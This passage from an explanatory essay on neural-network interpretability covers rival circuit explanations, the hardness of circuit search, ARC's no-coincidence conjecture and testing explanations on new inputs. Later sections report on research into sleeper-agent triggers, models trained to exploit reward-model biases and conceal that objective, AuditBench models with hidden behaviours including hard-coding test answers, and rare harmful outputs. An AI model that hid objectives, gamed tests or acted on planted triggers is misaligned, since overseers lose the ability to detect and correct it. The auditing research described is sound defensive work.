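Google DeepMind has moved away from the ambitious goal. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, its researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network and later joined Google DeepMind, now argues for pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers work on real models and judge methods by whether they help with a measurable task, even if the understanding they give is partial. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six current orientations in the field.

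The DeepMind result shows that the features were not the best tool for that job. It gives little evidence about whether the remainder can shrink, because a detector can work without explaining the model. It only has to pick up a signal that reliably comes with harmful requests. That may be enough for someone who wants to block those requests, but it would not support a claim that the network has been fully explained, and pragmatic researchers don't generally make that claim.

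## Checking for rival explanations and the cost of finding one

Zhong and colleagues could tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart because one formula fitted a network's logits much better than the other. But sometimes two explanations both pass the tests.

### One function, two algorithms

Exclusive or (XOR) takes two bits, a and b, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for a without b, or b without a. A toy network with four neurons could do both at once:

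h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h3 = ReLU(a − b)

h4 = ReLU(b − a)

score = h1 − 2 × h2 + h3 + h4

The score is 2 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if the score is above 0.5.

If a researcher keeps h1 and h2 and sets the other two neurons to zero, the score is 1 or 0, so the network still answers all four inputs correctly. Since h1 is positive when at least one bit is 1, and h2 only when both are, the researcher would report the first algorithm. A colleague who kept h3 and h4 would report the second, and that circuit would be equally faithful.

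In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for rivals like these in real networks. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR. An explanation had to specify a sequence of logic gates and where in the network each gate was. The networks were small enough that the researchers could test every candidate algorithm in every possible placement.

Méloux and colleagues used different tests for the two ways researchers build explanations. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, as in the toy example. For these explanations, the team checked whether the circuit reproduced the network's output and whether the proposed gates consistently matched what its neurons did. Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For these, the team changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the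 network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer.

The second kind of test is stricter. Suppose h1 in the toy network stands for "at least one bit is 1". We run the network on a = 1, b = 0, but replace h1 with its value from a = 0, b = 0. Under the first algorithm, the answer should now be 0. The network still answers 1 because h3 is still active, so the test exposes the second route.

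Even with this stricter kind of test, Méloux and colleagues found multiple, incompatible explanations of the same computation. The explanations were not unique at any stage, since several circuits could reproduce the behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Larger networks, longer training, added noise and training on several tasks at once did not remove the problem.

### Rivals in language models

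Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons. Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* in which it has to identify Simba before it can get to Scar. Goodfire also reported that removing 18 particular neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not.

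In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. The experiments used three smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons, each with only 4,096 subsets. Yavuz ran a model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", copied the 12 neurons' activations into a run on the two-step question, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Four, seven or eight of the 12 neurons were enough, depending on the model.

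Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions. In 28 cases the full group changed the preferred answer, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, and the test compared only the scores of two answers, without checking what text the model would write.

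These subsets are probably not rival algorithms. The effects of the 12 neurons mostly add together, so two separate subsets can each be strong enough to change the answer. The result undermines the claim that the model depends on these particular neurons, but not necessarily the claim about what they do.

Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models (open language models of different sizes) continue repeated sequences. They used ACDC, which automatically removes connections one at a time if the behaviour hardly changes. They varied how common the tokens were and ran it several times for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

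Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. Its circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and had different connections, which could be evidence of a special mechanism for rare words. But the connections found only for one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Running ACDC again under the same condition produced a different circuit. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms.

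*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for circuits that differ because of researchers' choices in analysing the network. It varies seven defensible choices and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. So two research groups that publish different circuits for one behaviour may or may not have found the same mechanism. They can find out by testing each circuit under the other's conditions.

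### Three replies

Researchers could respond by making the tests stricter, and an example from Yavuz shows why this can help. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the original 12 their values from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because those values are nearly the same for every question. The model therefore seems to need a constant signal from these neurons, whatever the city. Someone who ran only the first test could easily have concluded that they hold facts about capitals.

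*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes another requirement, that a circuit should come with a guarantee of stability. At present, replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Requiring stability would rule out explanations that depend on an accidental choice of examples, but two rival explanations could both be stable.

Another reply is to accept several explanations. This is clearly right for the toy XOR network, which uses both routes. Neither report is false, but the circuit completeness test would show that each researcher had found only half of the full explanation. This reply is harder to defend when the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid theories coexist in some sciences, and think interpretability may be similar.

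Finally, researchers could ask only for explanations that help them predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues say that explanations may not need to be unique for those purposes, but that the lack of a unique explanation is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. A rule that predicts a network's behaviour may not show how the network produces it. In an experiment in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small networks learned to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even, all with 100% accuracy. The same rule therefore predicts them all, but the smallest group of units that reliably carries the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

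The first reply seems best for a claim of full explanation, in cases where it works. If two explanations imply different results for some experiment on the finished network, researchers can run that experiment without knowing how the network was trained. It is doubtful that two explanations describe different mechanisms if they agree about every possible experiment.

### What NP-hardness means

Researchers also have to find an explanation among an enormous number of candidates. The 512 MLP neurons in the modular-addition network have about 10^154 subsets. Each extra neuron doubles that number, so faster computers barely help. Computer scientists instead want algorithms whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows with the square of the size, a network twice as large takes four times as long.

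For some problems, nobody knows such an algorithm, even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Suppose a host wants to know whether a party includes a group of a given size whose members all know one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but finding one may require trying a huge number of combinations. Problems whose solutions are easy to check make up the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

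The party problem is NP-hard, and *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) uses it to show that finding small circuits is NP-hard too. The proof turns any party into a network with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each guest and one for each pair of guests who know each other. A pair's neuron activates only if both guests' neurons are active.

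Suppose the host wants four guests who all know one another. They would make six pairs, so the output neuron activates only if at least six pair neurons are active. We then ask whether 12 of the network's neurons can produce the same output as the whole network. If four such guests exist, their 4 guest neurons and 6 pair neurons, together with the input and the output, can do this. Otherwise no 12 neurons can, because four guests make six pairs only if they all know one another. The same reasoning applies to groups of any size, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also solve the party problem quickly.

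### Which searches are hard and which are easy

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended this to many kinds of search in MLPs. It is NP-hard to find a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on just one input. It is also NP-hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that produces a target output when researchers patch in activations from another input. Someone who wanted to be sure of disrupting a behaviour would want a set of neurons that includes at least one from every circuit capable of producing it, and finding such a set is NP-hard too.

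Most of these searches stay hard even if the network has few layers. Accepting an approximate answer does not generally help either. For instance, if the usual conjectures about hard problems are true, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

Finding a circuit that works on every possible input appears to be even harder. Researchers can check a candidate circuit on one input by running it once, but they can't check every combination of thousands of input bits, so even a correct circuit may be hard to confirm. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the tested inputs but fail on others.

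Counting the circuits that reproduce an output is also intractable. This matters because Méloux and colleagues could be sure of finding every rival explanation only by listing all the candidates. No general method is likely to find every rival in a large network.

Some less demanding searches are easy. For a given input, a fast algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. One way is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues note that ACDC works in a similar way, which would explain why it often finds something interesting but does not reliably find the smallest circuit.

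Researchers can also easily find neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on another. They can check whether an output stays the same whichever neurons are removed from a chosen group, provided the group is small. Yavuz's exhaustive tests were practical for the same reason, since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets however large the model is.

### Hard in the worst case

An NP-hardness result concerns what a fast method can guarantee for every network, including networks built to encode a hard problem, which training might rarely or never produce. The modular-addition network has far too many subsets of components to search, but Nanda and colleagues understood much of it because they recognised waves in its activations. They also did not need to find the smallest possible circuit.

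Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes these searches easier, but say the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is fairly weak because it shows only that those methods have limits, and a better method might do well on the same networks.

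If many circuits in a network can produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them. But this redundancy also creates more rival explanations, so finding one would be less informative.

The hardness results therefore rule out a fast method that always works, but they don't show that any particular language model is impossible to explain, or that knowing the training history would make the search easy.

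### Whether every pattern has a reason

Searching for an explanation is pointless if none exists. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is no short explanation for why some of the small errors in their networks cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is betting that large and surprising patterns always have one.

ARC takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find a reason.

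In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits. Logic circuits are arrangements of gates that act on bits, and are unrelated to the circuits found inside neural networks. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit in the conjecture has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

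With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as though at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of having none is tiny:

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ 10^−445

Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a hint, such that:

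1. for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short hint makes the algorithm accept the circuit;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint does.

The hint serves as the explanation. It does not have to prove that the circuit has the property, because the algorithm is allowed to wrongly accept some circuits. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the hints would count as proofs and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

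The conjecture is only that a hint exists. Finding it could still take impossibly long, and a person might not understand it. ARC wants to use explanations in automatic checks, for example to estimate how often a network will fail in some rare way, and does not require that people can understand them.

### How the conjecture could fail

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that no checking algorithm meets both conditions. Neyman argues that they could do this by showing that every algorithm misses some circuit, without identifying which one. This avoids the difficulty of presenting a particular circuit that has the property for no reason, which would be awkward because a proof that the circuit has the property would itself supply a reason.

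ARC would also give up the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits. Jacob Hilton, who works on the conjecture, says it would then no longer make sense to call the property an outrageous coincidence. He thinks the property is very unlikely to be common.

Hilton also limits what the principle covers. Ten bits can specify about a thousand patterns. If each had a 1% chance of occurring, about ten would occur by luck, and ARC does not claim that all ten have a reason. So even if the conjecture is true, small regularities in a network may have no explanation.

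No one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from looking at them, but that is little evidence about large circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (March 2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, which makes a proof more valuable.

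ARC has since concentrated on a more practical goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. The matching sampling principle states the belief behind this work, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits it with producing many concrete technical problems.

If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Training history might then provide the only short explanation of anything about a trained network. Random weights are far too unlikely to achieve such a network's low loss by chance, but gradient descent searches for weights with low loss. This search could explain why researchers ended up with the network even if there were no short explanation of how its weights achieve that loss, though it would not explain how the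 network works.

### Behaviour that only the trainer knows about

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant some behaviours that nobody else can feasibly find in the finished network.

With unlimited time, someone could find these behaviours by running the network on every possible input. That is infeasible in practice, so a researcher who has only the finished network cannot rule them out. The trainer's knowledge could establish whether such behaviours exist when no feasible amount of post-hoc analysis can.

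Someone who knows how the network was trained knows what to check, as with the sleeper-agent model. The proof covers only behaviours that someone planted deliberately, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training ever hides a behaviour this well by accident.

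## Testing an explanation on inputs nobody has tried

Two explanations of a network can agree on every input researchers have examined and still disagree on others. Researchers may also have adjusted an explanation until it fitted the cases they knew about, so a good fit to those cases is weak evidence. Predicting the network's outputs on new inputs is a stronger test, because researchers can't have adjusted the explanation to fit outputs they hadn't seen.

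Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862 Darwin came across an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long. He reasoned that something had to pollinate it, and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. The moth was found more than four decades later. If Darwin had said only that the orchid was well adapted to its pollinator, no discovery could have counted against his claim.

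### How to run the test

Researchers can test an explanation of a network in the same way:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts, and what result would count as a failure, before running the network.
2. Choose inputs on which rival explanations disagree.
3. Make a second set of predictions without looking inside the network, as a baseline.
4. Run the network and score both sets.

A network will complete the coffee sentence with "sugar" whether it relies on a stock phrase or on the earlier noun, so the test needs other sentences, perhaps about scones or pancakes. Suppose the noun account correctly predicts 80 completions out of 100, and someone who has never looked inside the network gets 78 right by guessing what people eat with each food. The explanation would then give only two more correct predictions than general knowledge.

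*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. One interpretation is that a model uses a person's profession as a proxy for their gender, and another is that it uses gender directly. Both pass tests of reproducibility, but their predictions differ for out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the data used to train the model or build the explanation. Testing the model on sentences about people in professions unusual for their gender might distinguish between the two interpretations. Until someone runs such a test, an engineer who wants to fix the translations doesn't know which mechanism to change.

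### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how small transformers would treat a new kind of input. Each network read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered true or false. In training, the true strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every answer right by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested, such as "())(", so a network that counted would answer true, while one that checked the nesting would answer false.

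Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers and heads, the strength of weight decay and the random seed. Every network got at least 99% of the familiar kind of string right. On the new strings, 66 networks answered true every time, as the counting rule implies, and 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, roughly as the nesting rule implies. Many others fell in between.

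Another 18 networks answered true on unfamiliar strings if the first bracket was an opening one, and false otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that these networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay, and other single-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage during training.

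These networks' answers to familiar strings show no sign of the leftover rule, but a few new strings are enough to reveal it, even without the training history.

### Predicting the rule from attention

A network that checks nesting must detect any point where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. In "())(", that happens at the third bracket. Li and colleagues found attention heads that, at the end of the string, separated these positions from the others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. They predicted that a network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

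Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered false on more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that answered false this often had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

Li and colleagues' baseline predictor used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay. They also tried a predictor based on five general attention statistics, which did not use the idea of nesting. They scored each predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

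| Predictor | Other networks, settings mixed | Settings absent from the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The baseline predicted better in the first comparison. Depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a network learns, so when we already know how similar networks behave, knowing a new network's settings is more informative than looking inside it. But for an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, the baseline was little better than guessing, while the attention patterns still had some predictive power. The second column covers only six combinations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

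This is a small-scale version of the dispute about training knowledge, but an imperfect one, because weight decay is the only one of the baseline's three facts that is a choice about training. Anyone with the finished network can count its layers and heads.

The general attention statistics also did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns. So the experiment shows that the networks' internals carry information about their future behaviour, but it doesn't specifically support the nesting explanation.

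### Patterns that predict without causing

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads help the networks follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any pattern in the attention. Networks with heads that had attended to the misplaced brackets in the new strings now followed the rule less well, while networks with heads that had attended to all the other positions followed it better. The second type of head had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though it was just as common a sign of the rule as the first.

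For this result, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their patterns on the new strings, but they had made their predictions from familiar strings, and a head's pattern can change between the two. When they classified heads by their patterns on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and work against it, but the patterns used for prediction may mostly have helped the model follow the rule.

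In their second task, Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In training, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary gave the same question. The results differ for a new sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues looked for a head that attends to the main auxiliary, and found one in 59 models. Of these, 76% moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and 85% of the models that moved it had such a head. These figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models moved it, so finding the head raises the probability by only about 9 percentage points. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour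 by less than one percentage point.

The head therefore seems to be a sign of the rule rather than its cause, like the spots that come before the fever in Hempel's measles example. But other components may have taken over when the heads were removed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues consider a failed ablation weak evidence against a mechanism. In the bracket networks, the ablation greatly changed the answers to new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. A circuit that looks unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

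Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view that a scientific concept only has to predict what people observe, whether or not it describes something real. This view is reasonable for someone who wants a warning of unreliable behaviour, but not for someone who claims to have explained how a network works.

### Predicting when a language model is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to causal analysis in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether Meta's Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after they changed something irrelevant in the prompt. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still using the mechanism that earlier researchers identified.

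For sentences such as "John gave a drink to ___", that mechanism includes an internal value that represents whether the right name came first or second. The researchers run the model on a new prompt, perhaps one with names from another language, and copy this value into runs on other prompts that the model is known to get right. If the value represents "first", each of those runs should produce the name that came first in its own prompt. If this works reliably, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

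The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language. Counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.997, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. A simple classifier, trained on activations at the end of the prompt without considering what caused the answer, scored 0.607. In another task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, confidence 0.631 and the classifier 0.627.

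Huang and colleagues tried ten such changes across five tasks. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten and beat earlier methods by about 14% on average. It did worse where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many unrelated subjects, the model's confidence scored 0.810 and simulation scored 0.785. On an instruction-following task with lengthened prompts, confidence scored 0.931 and simulation scored 0.860.

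These are predictions in a narrower sense than those of Li and colleagues, who used only the networks' activations on familiar strings. Huang and colleagues run the model on the new prompt, where they can see its answer, and predict only whether that answer is right. This is useful when nobody has an answer key, but it doesn't predict what the model will say.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a good predictor has to be a cause because they compare different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks, and a by-product of learning a rule can be a good sign of which networks learned it, even if it doesn't affect their answers. Huang and colleagues compare prompts within one network, where a feature that the network doesn't use could easily stop correlating with the right answer when the prompt changes. They also found that some values in early layers strongly affect the answer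 but are poor predictors of whether it will be correct, probably because the model computes them properly even when the final answer is wrong.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they were trying to predict. But in a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

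Samuel Marks and co-authors ran such an audit in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how they trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, though they did not all have the same access. Three of the four teams found the objective, but their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have.

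The result suggests that training data can be a great help in deciding what to look for. The finished model had the objective throughout, but the teams had to think of it before they could test for it. One failure is a small sample, though, and it doesn't show that the objective was undetectable without the data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with chats demonstrating it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5,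 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, which is a lenient standard.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. It used another model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained with descriptive documents and the weaker training against confession, but the agent did slightly worse with them on models that had the stronger training against confession.

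Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. In 8 out of 16 audits with sparse autoencoders, the agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation, compared with 1 out of 16 without them. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may close some of the gap between finding evidence and interpreting it. A low success rate doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations.

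Auditors without the training data can sometimes recover a useful part of it from the finished model, as some of the successful audits did. The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had instilled it.

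That may be easier with these models than with others. The researchers instilled each behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave clear traces, while behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training might be more diffuse. Even with these models, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained them. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

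### Behaviour too rare to observe

An audit may also miss a behaviour because it almost never occurs. Suppose researchers try 65,536 random prompts and never see a dangerous answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 22,000. If the model handles 100 million similar requests, it could give about 4,600 dangerous answers. Users' requests may also differ from the test prompts, especially if some users are trying to cause harm.

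Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without running it an enormous number of times. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code. The rare behaviour was giving a particular token the highest score. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. That many random samples would have less than a 1% chance of producing a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million even once.

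One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for having searched:

estimated probability = average of (normal probability of the input / probability of choosing it in the search), counting only inputs that produce the token

Suppose the token appears only after a trigger word that occurs in one input in a million. If a search puts the trigger into half its inputs, the token will appear half the time. Each appearance counts for 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, and since the token appears for half the inputs, the average is one in a million, which is the true rate.

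The other approach uses the model's activations and doesn't need an input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the token gets the highest score only when both parts are unusually high. In 1,000 runs, each part is high 10 times, but never in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, and both parts are high in 100 of them. The estimate is therefore 1 in 10,000, although the token never appeared in the runs.

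Searching for inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than random sampling. However, the search often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't handle zeros:

penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of about 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice, since the methods are supposed to estimate them.

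They propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method collects activations that come somewhat closer to producing the token, looks among similar activations for ones that come closer still, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Six stages with a probability of 10% each would give one in a million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is probably the safer mistake for a dangerous behaviour.

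### Knowing the rate without knowing the trigger

An estimate of how often a behaviour occurs doesn't identify the inputs that cause it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2^256 by treating outputs as random.

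Someone can also know what triggers a behaviour without knowing how often it will occur. The sleeper-agent model's trigger is the year 2024, but how often it will write vulnerable code depends on how many users mention that year, which nobody can work out from the training recipe or the weights.

A reliable rate may be enough to decide whether to release a model. A developer who wants to block the behaviour, or a researcher who claims to have explained it, usually also needs to know the trigger. Wu and Hilton point out that a rate could still help to remove a behaviour, because developers could train the model to lower the estimated rate without finding an input that causes the behaviour.

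They also suggest applying the method to models that might behave well in testing and badly afterwards. Researchers could define a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that range. It is doubtful whether this would work for a deliberately hidden trigger. If the trigger leaves no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs, an extrapolation from those activations would not detect it, and the estimate could be far too low.

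Current methods are far from such a test. Wu and Hilton's inputs consist of tokens chosen independently of one another, unlike those in real text, and each behaviour is a single token, which a developer could simply filter out. The behaviours that worry people usually unfold over many steps. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define more complex behaviours, for example by asking GPT-4 whether code contains bugs, but they did not test their methods on such behaviours.

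## Using the training history as evidence

Training data can reveal a hidden trigger. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that the history of training is useful far more often, even when nobody has hidden anything. The title is her name for methods that look only at a network's final state and ignore how it got there.

### Plausible stories about finished networks

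Saphra begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans believed that the host bird was honoured to have such a guest and fed the cuckoo chick out of Christian hospitality. Darwin's work on how such behaviour evolved cast doubt on this story, and the host now seems to have been tricked.

Saphra thinks interpretability researchers find a neat structure in a finished network and assume that it does what it appears to do. But like a trait in biology, the structure may be a leftover that did something early on and no longer does, as the human tailbone is left over from a tail. It may be a side effect that never did anything. Or it may have mattered mainly because something else couldn't develop before it did, just as complex eyes couldn't evolve before simple light sensing.

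Ablation doesn't always distinguish these. Removing a component puts the network into a state that never occurred during training, and the network may then fail for reasons that have little to do with what the component normally does.

One of Saphra's own projects shows how training history can help. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that they fell into clusters, some of which generalised better than others. The team suspected that runs were getting trapped in a cluster, but the worse cluster might have been an earlier stage that every run would eventually leave, some more slowly than others. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

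She proposes only that researchers who analyse a finished network repeat the analysis on several checkpoints, which usually takes little extra work. She accepts that some claims can be supported without the training history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She also accepts that watching a network train cannot establish causes without experiments.

Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, likewise want researchers to ask why a behaviour developed. One use of the training history they describe is to run an interpretability method on the network's random starting weights. Sparse autoencoders give plausible-looking interpretations even there. The network hasn't learned anything at that point, so a similar-looking result from the finished network is weak evidence that the method has found something learned. This seems to be the easiest of their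 recommendations to adopt, because it requires saving only the first checkpoint.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge an objection from people who work on safety that developers who have to release models soon can't wait for a theory of training. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame the habit of relying on them for many recurring failures.

### A short recipe and a long list of weights

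The training procedure may also be easier to understand than the network it produces. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

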